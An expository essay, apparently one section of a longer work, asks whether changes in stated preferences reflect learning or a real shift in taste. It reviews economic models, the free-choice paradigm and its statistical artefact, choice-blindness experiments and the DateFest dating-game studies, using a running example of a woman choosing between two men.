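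Dietrich and List give the example of car buyers who used to prefer big, convenient SUVs but switched to small cars once energy efficiency became salient, even though they had always known that SUVs burn a lot of fuel. Petrol also became more expensive, and Dietrich and List only presume that some change in preference would remain after accounting for this, so the example illustrates their model but does little to support it. Their better argument is that dimensions can stop mattering. Someone who grows rich may stop caring about poverty but still remember everything they knew about it, which is hard to describe as learning.

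An economist could still redescribe such cases as learning by adding more possibilities for the person to have beliefs about. Dietrich and List reply that this assumes people have beliefs about an unnaturally complicated set of possibilities. I think that is a good reason to prefer their model for the rich man, but we can't tell from it what happened to Nora.

A model that lets tastes change can easily fit any set of choices. Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, avoid this by fixing how a person ranks combinations of attributes and letting only the set of relevant attributes change. An employer who considers the same attributes relevant this year as last year must then make the same choices. A full test of the model would require observing the employer's choices from every possible group of candidates in every period.

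Some ambiguity remains even with all those choices. One employer may consider race and see no reason to favour anyone, while another refuses on principle to consider it. Their choices look the same until both hear of an affirmative action policy. The first employer may then start to favour Black candidates, while the second may change nothing.

In Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, people partly choose what to value. They adopt "worldviews", which shape how they judge their experiences, and they assess a possible new worldview partly by its own standards and partly by the ones they hold now:

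score = (1 − λ) × value under the new worldview + λ × value under the current worldview

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and a lower λ means a more flexible mindset. In a simplified version, Nora's two sets of weights are two worldviews. While Marcus is available, she can keep her January weights and choose him, for a score of 28. Changing her weights and choosing Daniel scores 28 − 4λ, which is lower, so she keeps her January weights. Once Marcus has turned her down, Daniel is worth 24 if she keeps those weights and 28 − 4λ if she changes them, so she changes them if she has any flexibility (λ < 1).

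If Marcus then writes to say he made a mistake, Nora can stay with Daniel, which gives her 28, or return to her January weights and choose Marcus, which gives her 28 − 4λ. She stays with Daniel. Elster would have treated her still preferring Daniel when Marcus is available again as a sign of learning, but in this model Nora has learned nothing. Like Pettigrew's averages, the calculation assumes that scores under different weights can be compared.

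Bernheim and colleagues also analyse a person who finds one worldview more satisfying than another whatever they do. Someone who starts far enough from the more satisfying worldview moves towards it in steps, through mixtures of the two, and only the last step changes what they choose. To an observer, this process would look like slow learning.

### Learning one's own weights from mixed experiences

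Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, go back to fixed tastes and ask what a person can find out about them. The consumer in their model knows what is in each bundle of goods or attributes, but not how much she values each part. She experiences only the total, plus some random noise:

enjoyment = baseline + sum of (true weight × amount of attribute) + noise

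She estimates her weights by finding those that best fit everything she has experienced, as in an ordinary regression.

Suppose a man scores 1 on a trait if he has it and 0 if he doesn't, and the baseline is 0. Nora's true weights are 2 for attractiveness and 2 for patience. She spends an evening with an attractive, impatient man, and her enjoyment is 3 because it happens to be a good night. With a patient, unattractive man, it is 1 because she has a headache. With a third man, who is both attractive and patient, it is 4. Weights of 3 for attractiveness and 1 for patience fit all three evenings perfectly, so her estimates overrate attractiveness by 1 and underrate patience by 1.

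What she learns next depends on whom she meets:

- **Another man with both traits.** She expects 3 + 1 = 4 and, on average, gets 2 + 2 = 4. Nothing surprises her, so her estimates stay at 3 and 1, on average, however many such men she meets.
- **Another patient, unattractive man.** She expects 1 and, on an ordinary night, gets 2. Her estimate for patience rises to 1.4 and her estimate for attractiveness falls to 2.8.

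It may seem odd that an unattractive man lowers her estimate for attractiveness. The reason is the third evening. If patience deserves more of the credit for how well that went, looks deserve less. Had Nora never met a man with both traits, the same surprise would have raised patience to 1.5 and left attractiveness at 3. Della Lena and colleagues write the general rule as

new estimates = old estimates + (attribution × surprise)

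where the surprise is actual enjoyment minus expected enjoyment, and the attribution depends on which attributes have appeared together in the past. After three ordinary evenings with patient, unattractive men, Nora's estimates are about 2.67 and 1.67. Applied to the original scores out of 10, they put Daniel ahead of Marcus by 28.3 to 28. Her ranking has reversed and her true weights have been 2 and 2 all along.

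Nora can't learn from a bundle of traits if her errors about them cancel out. If she overrated looks by 2 and underrated patience by 1, she wouldn't correct either estimate by meeting men with twice as much patience as looks. Other bundles can make an error worse. Daniel has some of both traits, 0.5 and 0.9 on the new scale, and an ordinary evening with him after the first three would raise her estimate for patience to about 1.12. It would also raise her estimate for attractiveness slightly, to 3.01, because she gives his looks some of the credit for a better evening than she expected.

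The extreme case is a service that introduces Nora only to men who have both traits or neither. She would then learn the sum of the two weights but never how to divide it between the traits, since weights of 3 and 1 predict the same outcome for every date as 2 and 2 or 0 and 4. In the model, people eventually learn their true weights only if their experiences keep varying in every direction, and they learn fastest by meeting one attribute at a time. People looking for partners will learn more slowly than that, because every date has many attributes at once.

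In Delaney and colleagues' fruit experiment, people stayed wrong about the fruits they had stopped buying, but Nora can stay wrong even about traits she meets every week. A provider who knew her errors could exploit this. One who didn't could still slow her learning by repeating the combinations of traits she has met most often, as a platform does when it keeps recommending what is already popular. To speed up her learning, the provider would show her men whose traits depart from the usual combinations, being more patient and less attractive than usual.

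Della Lena and colleagues illustrate the updating rule with 680 films, treating actors as attributes and box office earnings as enjoyment. When Cate Blanchett appeared in *Thor: Ragnarok*, the estimates for Robert Downey Jr. and Leonardo DiCaprio fell and the one for Samuel L. Jackson rose, although none of the three counted as being in that film. They say the exercise isn't evidence for the model. Its main lesson for stated preferences is that someone with stable tastes can give answers that shift and seem to depend on context if their experiences were badly arranged.

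### What a learner can't predict

All these models can reverse a ranking, so we need a pattern that learning would produce but a change of taste might not. One candidate is that a good learner can't predict which way she will change her mind. If Nora expects next month's evidence to raise her estimate of how much patience matters to her, she should raise it today.

Suppose Nora's weight for patience is fixed at either 1 or 3 and she thinks the two are equally likely, so her estimate is 2. An evening with a patient man goes well with probability 3/4 if the weight is 3 and 1/4 if it is 1. After a good evening, she thinks the weight is 3 with probability 3/4, and her estimate rises to 2.5. After a dull one, it falls to 1.5. She expects good and dull evenings equally often, so the average of her future estimates is 2, the same as her current estimate.

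The general argument is short. Let w be the true weight, and let today's estimate be the expected value of w given what Nora knows today. Tomorrow's estimate is the expected value of w given what she knows tomorrow, which includes everything she knows today. Averaging over what she might find out gives

E[tomorrow's estimate | today's information] = E[w | today's information] = today's estimate

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its current value. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) uses this property to distinguish changing beliefs about a fixed taste from a change in the taste itself. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) shows that choices observed over time can separate gradual learning about one's taste from tastes that evolve, whereas choices at a single time can't. Both models in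 that comparison rule out incorrect beliefs about the future, and the test depends heavily on that condition.

Suppose half of the women who join the service have a weight of 3 for patience, but each woman initially gives that weight a probability of only 1/5. Her estimate is then 1.4. It rises to 1.86 after a good evening and falls to 1.15 after a dull one. She expects a good evening with probability 0.35, so she expects her estimate to remain 1.4 on average. In fact half the evenings go well, and the average estimate rises to about 1.5. The service could predict this rise from its records, although no woman's taste changed and each updated correctly on the evidence she had.

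Predictable drift therefore rules out learning from correct priors, provided that the person also had the information used to make the prediction, but it doesn't rule out learning from biased priors. In the previous example, anyone who knew that Nora overrated looks could predict which way her stated preferences would move after an evening with a patient, unattractive man. Delaney and colleagues could likewise have predicted that people made to buy the fruits they had avoided would, on average, raise their guesses.

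Other things also produce predictable drift. The listener in Stigler and Becker's model will consume more music appreciation as their skill grows, though they won't necessarily spend more time or money on it. The chooser in Bernheim and colleagues' model moves step by step towards the more satisfying worldview. Noise also produces predictable drift, through regression to the mean, so a researcher running the test should avoid using the first answer to predict the change. They should also avoid grouping people by what happened to them later. In Driebe and colleagues' study, parents came to care more about having a family-oriented partner, but the researchers grouped people partly by whether they had had a child since the first survey, which nobody knew when that survey was taken.

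Unpredictable change doesn't prove that someone is learning either, because tastes might wander at random. The size of the changes can help distinguish the two, because a learner starts with a limited amount of uncertainty and uses it up. When Nora thinks her weight is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the variance of her belief is 1. If her prior is correct, her squared revisions can't add up to more than 1 on average. A half-point revision adds 0.25 to the sum, so if the women in the service moved half a point up or down every month for a year, the total would be 3. That is far more than learning could produce, so either their tastes were changing or much of the movement was noise.

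## Laboratory experiments on whether choosing changes preferences

By the time Nora wrote her June list, she had chosen to go on seeing Daniel. Making that choice could have moved "patient" up the list even if she learned nothing from his company. Psychologists have studied this possibility since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced a procedure known as the free-choice paradigm:

1. People rate a set of items, such as appliances or art prints, by how much they like them.
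2. They choose between two items that they rated about the same.
3. They rate all the items again.

Researchers add the rise in the chosen item's rating to the fall in the rejected item's rating and call the total the spread. If someone rates a toaster and a lamp at 6, chooses the toaster, and then rates the toaster 7 and the lamp 5, the spread is 2. Over the next half-century, dozens of studies found a positive spread.

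The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. Someone who takes the toaster gives up the lamp's good points and accepts the toaster's flaws. They can ease the discomfort by coming to like the toaster more and the lamp less. If this is right, choosing causes a preference shift, because the person has learned nothing new about either object. Experiments also found more spread after hard choices than after easy ones, as Festinger's theory predicts, since people have little to regret when they pick a favourite over something they dislike.

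Daryl Bem proposed instead that people work out what they like partly by observing what they do, much as they would work out what a stranger likes. Someone who remembers taking the toaster concludes that they must like it. This explanation is closer to preference learning, although the conclusion would be wrong if they took the toaster only because it was nearer.

### Spread without a change in preference

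Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the procedure can produce a spread even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose two prints are truly worth 5.5 and 4.5 to someone, but he first rates both a 5. He then chooses the one he likes more. If his second ratings are accurate, the chosen print rises half a point and the rejected one falls half a point. The spread is 1, although his liking for each print hasn't changed.

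This happens even if he sometimes picks the print he likes less. If he picks the one he prefers 80% of the time, the average spread is (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × −1) = 0.6. It falls to zero only if his choices are unrelated to his preferences. In effect, the researcher asks people which of two items they prefer, then treats their higher rating of that item as a new finding.

Chen and Risen found the same mistake in a 2007 experiment with four-year-olds. Children who liked three stickers equally chose between two of them, and then between the one they had rejected and the third. They took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time. When the experimenter gave them one of the first two stickers instead of letting them choose, they took the other one 53% of the time, so rejecting a sticker seemed to have made them like it less.

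Suppose, however, that each child had a slight but fixed order of preference. A child who picks sticker A over sticker B probably has one of three orders: ABC, ACB or CAB. C comes before B in two of them, so we should expect about a third of these children to choose B over C, even if choosing had no effect on them. The observed 37% is close to that.

To measure the artefact, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half of the students made this choice after the first ranking and before the second. The other half made it after the second ranking, so it could not affect either ranking. The average spread was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

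The students in that study made twelve choices and knew they would receive only one of the prints they chose, so they may not have had much dissonance to reduce. In a second study, Chen and Risen told 100 students that they would definitely get the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it (p = .06). If the difference is real, choosing caused about half of the spread in the usual procedure, and the rest was an artefact. The first study doesn't contradict this. With 40 students in each group, the standard error of the difference was about 0.67 places, so the study could easily have missed an effect of one place.

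Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment 10,000 times with artificial participants whose true preferences never changed. The simulations produced a clear spread after hard choices and hardly any after easy ones. Choosing between two items rated 7 gives us information that the ratings did not, but choosing an item rated 9 over one rated 3 adds little. Noise, as well as dissonance theory, can explain the difference between hard and easy choices.

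The artefact also undermines well-known evidence from an earlier study, which suggested that people can reduce dissonance without remembering what caused it. In that study, patients with amnesia showed a spread although they couldn't remember their choices. But Chen and Risen's students who chose after both rankings also showed a spread, so a spread without any memory of the choice need not come from reducing dissonance.

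### The error in Chen and Risen's proof

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the spread would always be positive on average if ratings and choices partly reflect stable preferences and the ratings contain some noise. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), showed that this claim is false. The proof assumes that, whatever the gap between two items' first ratings, the gap between their second ratings will be the same on average. But because of regression to the mean, a large first gap tends to be followed by a smaller one.

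One of their examples shows the error. Suppose one print is truly worth 1, 2 or 3 to a person and another is worth 2, 3 or 4, and that ratings are never off by more than one point. If the person first rates the prints 0 and 5, their true values must be 1 and 4. The second ratings will therefore be 3 points apart on average, compared with 5 the first time. If the person chooses the better print, the expected spread is 3 − 5 = −2. If they choose the worse one, it is +2. Someone who chooses the better print 90% of the time will have an average spread of (0.9 × −2) + (0.1 × 2) = −1.6. They will seem to like the prints they chose less than before, although their preferences did not change.

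Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved that Chen and Risen's claim holds when the two first ratings are equal, as long as people aren't truly indifferent every time they give equal ratings. When the ratings are unequal, fixed preferences can produce a positive or a negative spread, depending on the size of the gap between the ratings and the details of the model. The classical procedure is still invalid because a researcher can't assume the spread would be zero if choosing had no effect.

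Alós-Ferrer and Shi are more optimistic about the old experiments as a group. They argue that choosing probably did change preferences in many of them, because the artefact can go in either direction but published studies consistently found a positive spread. This argument is only partly convincing, because dissonance researchers deliberately used pairs with similar ratings, for which the artefact tends to be positive, and, as Alós-Ferrer and Shi acknowledge, studies that found a negative spread may have gone unpublished. The faulty proof also doesn't affect Chen and Risen's experiments, in which students who chose last showed a positive spread for prints they had ranked two places apart.

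### What remains without the artefact

Experimenters can measure the artefact and subtract it by putting the choice last, or avoid it by making sure that the choice reveals nothing about what the person likes. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that they were choosing between holiday destinations whose names appeared on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen actually showed meaningless strings of letters. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to destinations that a computer had chosen for them. Johansson (2013) used choice blindness for a similar purpose, leading people to believe they had chosen a face that they had rejected.

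Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with the artefact and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the classical procedure. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies designed to avoid the artefact, with 2,191 participants in total, and found an effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). Their results supported a real effect under several statistical methods, and they found no evidence that publication bias explained it.

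These experiments are the best evidence that something about making a choice changes people's later ratings, but the size of the effect is less certain. The studies averaged about 51 participants each, and tests for publication bias can easily miss it when most studies are small. Designs meant to remove the artefact may not remove all of it either. In one that Izuma and Murayama examined, the experimenter takes two equally rated items and pairs one with a better item, so that people will probably reject it, and the other with a worse item, so that people will probably choose it. But researchers using this design then dropped the cases in which people chose unexpectedly, which made the remaining choices informative about preferences again. An effect remained when those cases were included, but that analysis couldn't establish its size.

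It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Sharot's group asked people to rate the same holidays again three years later. Immediately after the choice, the spread had been larger than in a condition where the choice came last. Izuma and Murayama point out that the group reported no such difference after three years, and that the comparison was poor anyway because people in one condition chose three years later than people in the other.

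Some experiments have found no effect. In *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, participants who had been told to compare the items directly showed no sign that choosing had changed their preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a large preregistered experiment with real money and no deception. Participants first chose between a target lottery and an alternative that was randomly assigned to be obviously better or obviously worse. For example, a target that pays £10 half the time might be paired with a lottery that pays £12 or £8 half the time. Nearly everyone should make the obvious choice, so it reveals nothing about their tastes.

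Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. They picked the target almost equally often whether they had previously chosen or rejected it.

This is evidence against the idea that people come to like whatever they have chosen, but much weaker evidence against dissonance, because nobody has to regret giving up £8 for £10. People also knew the exact probabilities and prizes, so they had less room to change their opinion of a lottery than of a holiday or a man like Daniel. Alós-Ferrer and Granic distinguish the effect they tested from the effect of choices that involve a trade-off, and they leave the latter open.

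### Changing one's mind while deciding

Even if ratings really change, the change may happen before the choice. People often rate items quickly and think harder once they have to pick one. On this view, they refine their estimates while deciding, and the refined estimates lead to both the choice and the second ratings.

In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, Lee and Holyoak (2023) tried to observe this directly. They asked 178 people to rate 100 snacks on a 100-point scale, choose one snack from each of 50 pairs, and then rate all the snacks again. A third of the participants chose in the usual way, by clicking on a picture. Another third rated both snacks on sliders and then clicked on a picture. The rest only used the sliders, and the snack they rated higher counted as their choice.

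Among people who used the sliders and then clicked, the spread was already 4.0 points before they reported a choice. It was 6.5 points among those who only used the sliders. By the final ratings, the spread had fallen to about 2 points in both groups, about the same as for people who only clicked. People chose faster and more confidently when the spread at the time of choice was larger. Lee and Holyoak conclude that the spread helps people decide and then partly fades.

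The figure of 6.5 is probably too high, because someone who accidentally moves a slider too far to the right gives that snack a higher rating and also makes it the chosen one. Separate clicks reduce this problem, so 4.0 is more trustworthy. Lee and Holyoak also report that a larger spread before the choice went with a larger decline afterwards, with average correlations of −.50 and −.43 in the two groups. This is weak evidence of fading, because the slider rating is the end point of the first change and the starting point of the second. Independent noise of equal size in all three ratings would alone produce a correlation of about −.50.

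The timing of the change is also uncertain. Lee and Holyoak acknowledge that people may have silently decided on a snack and then adjusted the sliders to match. In that case, the change would have come after the decision but before the click. Their results don't rule out further changes after the choice.

Lee and Holyoak have a better argument against noise as the whole explanation. If preferences are fixed and both sets of ratings are equally noisy, first and second ratings should predict choices about equally well. Among people who chose in the usual way, differences in the first ratings explained 43% of the variation in choices, and differences in the second explained 48%. But people may have rated more carefully the second time, which would also make those ratings more accurate. The comparison also can't distinguish refinement from dissonance, because both would bring the second ratings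 closer to the choices.

In *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, Lee and Pezzulo (2026) describe how refinement might work. In their models, people gradually gather evidence about two options until one is far enough ahead. They give the example of someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly because both taste good. Taste can't settle the choice, so the person also considers health and picks the orange. With invented scores, both might get 9 for taste, while the chocolate gets 3 for health and the orange gets 8. The first ratings, based on taste alone, are both 9. If health then counts as much as taste, the ratings become 6 for the chocolate and 8.5 for the orange, a spread of 2.5.

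Whether this person's preferences have changed depends on why they ignored health at first. If they had always cared about it but forgot to consider it when rating snacks one at a time, their first ratings were poor estimates of what they wanted. If comparing the snacks made health matter more to them, their preferences changed. Dietrich and List would say that health had become motivationally salient. Refinement can be either learning or a preference shift, and we couldn't tell which by showing that the change came before the choice.

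Lee and Pezzulo tested their models using data from 457 people. The models produced more spread after hard choices, as in real experiments. This makes refinement a plausible cause of the spread but doesn't rule out dissonance as another, so the paper goes too far in concluding that the models can fully explain the phenomenon without dissonance. For hard choices, the models produced an average spread about three times as large as the real one. Lee and Pezzulo also calculated the simulated spread from the evidence gathered by the end of the decision, because they had no model of how people rate items afterwards.

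Preferences may also drift for reasons unrelated to choosing. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 30 people who had said how much they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks and then made 210 choices between the snacks. They predicted the choices better by assuming that a snack's value rose each time someone chose it and fell each time someone rejected it, by about 18 cents on average.

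To check whether this merely corrected inaccurate prices, they ran the same calculation with the choices in reverse order. If the true values were fixed, the order shouldn't matter, but the calculation worked better in the original order. This result held in a second dataset but not in a third, where people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less.

These results are good evidence that the values changed, but weaker evidence that choosing changed them. Someone who starts to crave salt halfway through will choose salty snacks for a while, and the calculation will show a rise in value for each of those snacks. Zylberberg and colleagues reproduced the main patterns in the data with a model in which a person's impression of a snack carries over from one choice to the next, and choosing it has no separate effect. They say they can't determine whether the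 changes happened during or after each decision.

### Separating refinement from an effect of the choice

The most direct test is to let chance make the choice while the person believes they made it. Thinking harder about two holidays might help someone estimate how much they would enjoy each, but it wouldn't systematically favour the one that an experimenter picked at random. If people still come to prefer that one, believing that they chose it must have had some effect. Sharot's experiment with the two-millisecond display found this, which is evidence against the view that refinement explains everything. But Izuma and Murayama note that the result was significant only on a one-tailed test, so the experiment needs repeating with many more people. Even a positive result wouldn't show whether people were reducing dissonance or, as Bem suggested, drawing a false conclusion about their own tastes.

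A researcher could also have people compare two items carefully without choosing, rate them again, and only then choose. If refinement is responsible, the second ratings should already have shifted towards the item they later choose, and by more than in people who rate twice without comparing. Dissonance from the choice can't explain that difference. But some people would probably make up their minds during the comparison, as some may have done with Lee and Holyoak's sliders.

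That problem matters less if the experiment treats people differently only after they have chosen. Suppose people choose between two posters, and the researcher then tells a random half that the choice is final and the other half that they can swap next week. Both groups have done the same thinking before the choice, so refinement during the decision predicts the same spread in each. Dissonance predicts more spread among those who cannot swap. People who can still swap may keep thinking about the posters, so the researcher should collect the second ratings right away.

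## Experiments that misreport a choice or teach a new criterion

Sharot's participants believed they had chosen between holidays whose names never appeared on the screen. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) let people make a real choice, then handed them the option they had turned down as if it were the one they had chosen.

The 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each pair. For six of the pairs, they then explained their choice while looking at the photograph again. The experimenter secretly switched some of these photographs with a card trick:

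1. Behind each photograph, she hides a second card showing the other face.
2. She lays the cards face down, and the participant points to the one they prefer.
3. She slides the hidden card across to the participant and pulls the card left behind into her lap.
4. The participant picks up the face they rejected and explains why they chose it.

Participants did not notice the switch on the great majority of switched trials. The British Psychological Society reports that their explanations of these choices did not differ from explanations of their real ones in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. It is another reason to be careful with interviews, since people can give fluent, sincere reasons for choices they never made.

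Researchers have since found choice blindness in people's judgments about the taste of jam, the smell of tea and moral issues. In 2026, researchers looked for it in people who compare AI models' answers.

### Whether people come to prefer the face they rejected

People can miss a switch without changing their preference. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) therefore repeated the card trick with 40 people and measured their preferences afterwards. Each participant explained six choices, three of them switched, and rated both faces in each of these pairs out of 10. They then chose between the faces in every pair again, without any switches, and finally rated each face on its own.

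Participants noticed 11% of the switches immediately and another 9% when they saw their original choice again during the first ratings. For a further 13%, they said only at the end that something had seemed odd. The results below include the switches they noticed.

| | Choice not switched | Choice switched |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same face the second time | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| First ratings: original choice minus rejected face | 1.49 | −0.35 |
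| Final ratings: original choice minus rejected face | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The switch removed most of the preference for the original choice, though people still slightly favoured it on average in the final ratings. Most of the change came from higher ratings of the rejected face, which averaged 5.2 after a switch and 4.6 otherwise. The original choice averaged 5.5 after a switch and 5.7 otherwise, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

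When people failed to notice the switch, they repeated their original choice 43.8% of the time, compared with 82.5% when they noticed it. But people who barely prefer one face are probably less likely to notice a switch, and they are also more likely to choose differently the second time. Comparing all switched choices with all unswitched ones is safer, because the experimenters decided at random which choices to switch.

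This random switching also avoids Chen and Risen's objection that choices reflect preferences people already had. Suppose 100 people see the same pair and 80 choose the left face. The experimenter switches the photographs for half of those 80 and half of the other 20. Fifty people then receive the left face, and 40 of them had chosen it. The other 50 receive the right face, and 40 of them had also chosen the left one. The two groups started with the same tastes, so the face a person receives is unrelated to what they liked. If the groups' preferences later differ, something after the choice must have caused the difference.

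Johansson and colleagues made this comparison with their own data. In the final ratings, people who had received the left face as their choice rated it 0.9 points above the right face. Those who had received the right face rated the left face 0.1 points below the right. The difference between the two groups was 0.73 standard deviations, much larger than Izuma and Murayama's average of 0.26.

People also spend longer looking at the face they receive, and familiarity alone can make a face more attractive. In a second experiment to test this, 20 people looked at one face from each pair for ten seconds, knowing whether they had chosen it. They repeated their original choice 88.3% of the time after looking at the chosen face and 78.3% after looking at the rejected one. Another 20 people, who went through the card trick, repeated their original choice 83.3% of the time without a switch and 61.6%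 with one.

Johansson and colleagues conclude that exposure can't explain the effect of the card-trick switch. That conclusion is too strong, because consistency fell by 10 points with exposure alone and by about 22 with the switch. With so few people, the 10-point fall could be due to chance, but exposure could also account for nearly half of the effect.

Participants may also have noticed more switches than they admitted and played along. But in an eye-tracking experiment, the group found that people's pupils widened when they reported a switch and not when they did not report one, which suggests that they had missed the unreported switches. Johansson and colleagues take the lack of surprise as evidence for Bem's theory over dissonance. But someone who sincerely believes that they turned down the other face can still feel dissonance about it, as after an ordinary choice.

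People sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject the outcome they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that participants confidently rejected it when they had reached it through an incorrect action, and that this also changed their later preferences.

### Political opinions a week later

People may change their minds easily about a stranger's face because so little depends on it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar deception with political opinions. In the first of its two experiments, 140 people rated a series of political statements and said how certain they were. The researchers then showed them some of their answers, after secretly altering half of those answers. One group only had to acknowledge the answers, while the other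 also had to argue for them. Everyone rated the statements again later in the session and a week afterwards.

Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. Their later ratings moved towards the altered answers, and the change lasted at least a week. People more involved in politics were no less susceptible, though those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking corrected more of the alterations.

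Some of this movement might occur without deception, because regression to the mean would also pull an extreme first answer towards the altered one. But regression can't easily explain why the change was larger among people who had argued for the altered answers, because it should also affect those who hadn't. In *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg also concludes that confabulation, or making up reasons for an attitude one didn't express, contributes to the change.

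However, those reasons may be good. Someone who has to defend a higher fuel tax might think of a benefit they had never considered and support the tax because of it. They would have learned something, even though only a false record prompted them to look for it. Others may have remembered the altered answer and repeated it to be consistent. A week is long enough to rule out a passing mood, but too short to show whether the new opinion would last until an election.

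### Liking an attribute and saying that one likes it

Nora could be wrong about a criterion even if nobody has tampered with her answers. Ledgerwood, Eastwick and Smith (2018) distinguish two kinds of preference for an attribute. A functional preference is how strongly someone's liking rises with the attribute across a set of examples, such as how much more they enjoy a dessert the sweeter it is. A summarized preference is their general opinion of the attribute, such as "I like sweet desserts". Nora's lists contain summarized preferences. Measuring her functional preference for patience would require her reactions to men who differed in patience.

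Suppose she meets four men who score 2, 4, 6 and 8 for patience, and her enjoyment of the evenings is 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each extra point of patience adds half a point of enjoyment. If all four men had also been funnier, her enjoyment might have been 5, 6, 7 and 8. Each point of patience would still add half a point, but she would remember better evenings with patient men and might conclude that she likes patience more.

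da Silva Frost, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Summarized Attribute Preferences Have Unique Antecedents and Consequences*, tested whether people make this mistake. They showed 94 people who were attracted to women a series of 24 women's faces, each with a score for an unfamiliar trait called "Reditry". The scores actually measured how babyfaced each woman looked, but giving the trait an invented name kept participants from relying on opinions they already had. Half saw a generally more likeable set of faces. The researchers chose the two sets so that the relationship between babyfacedness and likeability was the same in both.

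Participants rated their romantic interest in each face and then said how much they liked Reditry in a partner, on a scale from −4 to 4. Those who saw the more likeable faces gave Reditry an average of 0.18, compared with −0.89 in the other group. But interest in a face rose with its Reditry at about the same rate in both groups. In a second experiment, with 167 people and men's faces, the averages were −0.34 and −1.00, and the relationship between Reditry and interest was again similar in the two groups.

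Psychologists find the same error when people judge causes. If bacteria survive often, people tend to think that a chemical helps them survive, even when the bacteria survive just as often without it. In the Reditry experiments, each functional preference came from only 24 ratings, so the measure was noisy and could have missed a modest difference between the groups. But the researchers had matched the sets beforehand, so such a difference is unlikely to explain the result. A greater limitation is that nobody had an opinion of Reditry before the experiment. Nora has had years to form an opinion about patience, so a few good evenings should change it less.

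Even for familiar traits, though, the two kinds of preference are only loosely related. When da Silva Frost and colleagues used photographs from real dating profiles, the two preferences correlated at .18 for intelligence and .08 for confidence.

A stated criterion may still affect whom someone meets. In a third experiment, 570 people rated their interest in a dating website described as offering partners high in Reditry. Their summarized preferences predicted this interest with a correlation of .40, compared with .07 for their functional preferences. When they instead chose between two websites after seeing photographs of members, the correlations were .02 for summarized preferences and .09 for functional ones, a difference that could be chance. The .40 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because asking people whether they like Reditry is close to asking whether they would join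 a website full of people who have it. Still, a matching service acts on descriptions, so if Nora overstates how much she likes patience, it may keep introducing her to patient men.

### Teaching people a criterion with a dating game

To change a criterion deliberately, researchers need to control which experiences are paired with it. *How do people translate their experiences into abstract attribute preferences?* (Eastwick, Smith and Ledgerwood, 2019) introduced a game for this purpose called DateFest, which originally used aliens with invented traits. *Experimental Tests of the Role of Ideal Partner Preferences in Relationships* (da Silva Frost and Eastwick, 2025) adapted the game to human faces and tested people who were attracted to men and already had a partner.

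Players meet 24 men at a party. They see each man's face and his scores for Reditry and sense of humour, and decide whether to go on a date with him. Half of the men are good dates, which earn the player 10 points, and half are bad dates, which lose the player 10. Players who decline a date still find out how it would have gone. In the strong version, the good dates average 53 points higher in Reditry than the bad ones, on a scale of about 120. In the weak version, the gap is 7 points. The men's average Reditry is the same in both versions.

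The article reports an experiment on Reditry with 1,639 participants and another in which the researchers called the trait by its real name, youthfulness. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists rewired people's romantic "type" using a made-up trait*, gives 2,027 participants for the second experiment. da Silva Frost (2024), in *Bias in Evaluations in Intergroup and Interpersonal Contexts*, a dissertation with fuller results, gives 2,332. The table shows the dissertation's averages for the strong and weak versions, with the difference between them, in standard deviations, in brackets.

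| Measure | Reditry: strong and weak | Youthfulness: strong and weak |
|---|---|---|
| Importance in an ideal partner (1–9) | 6.55 and 5.06 (0.77) | 5.87 and 5.30 (0.36) |
| How much of it the current partner has (1–12) | 8.84 and 7.24 (0.70) | 8.61 and 8.09 (0.24) |
| Interest in a website for partners high in it (1–9) | 5.97 and 4.62 (0.55) | 4.67 and 4.04 (0.28) |
| Satisfaction with the relationship (1–9) | 7.55 and 7.51 (0.03) | 7.78 and 7.67 (0.08) |

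The game clearly changed what people said they wanted. In an earlier experiment with 403 people, the contrast between the versions was smaller (gaps of 42 and 23 points), and the importance of Reditry changed about half as much, by 0.38 standard deviations. Their stated ideals for sense of humour, which was equally rewarding in both versions, hardly differed.

Participants' partners can't have become more babyfaced during the game, so the second row must reflect a change in how participants saw them or used the word. Players of the strong version also saw more Reditry in themselves and their friends, but less in someone they disliked. They seem to have learned that Reditry was good and then seen it in people they already liked. They were also more likely to describe their partner's youthfulness as energetic than as childish. Part of the change was therefore in what the criterion meant to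 them, as when "well educated" came to mean wide reading for Nora.

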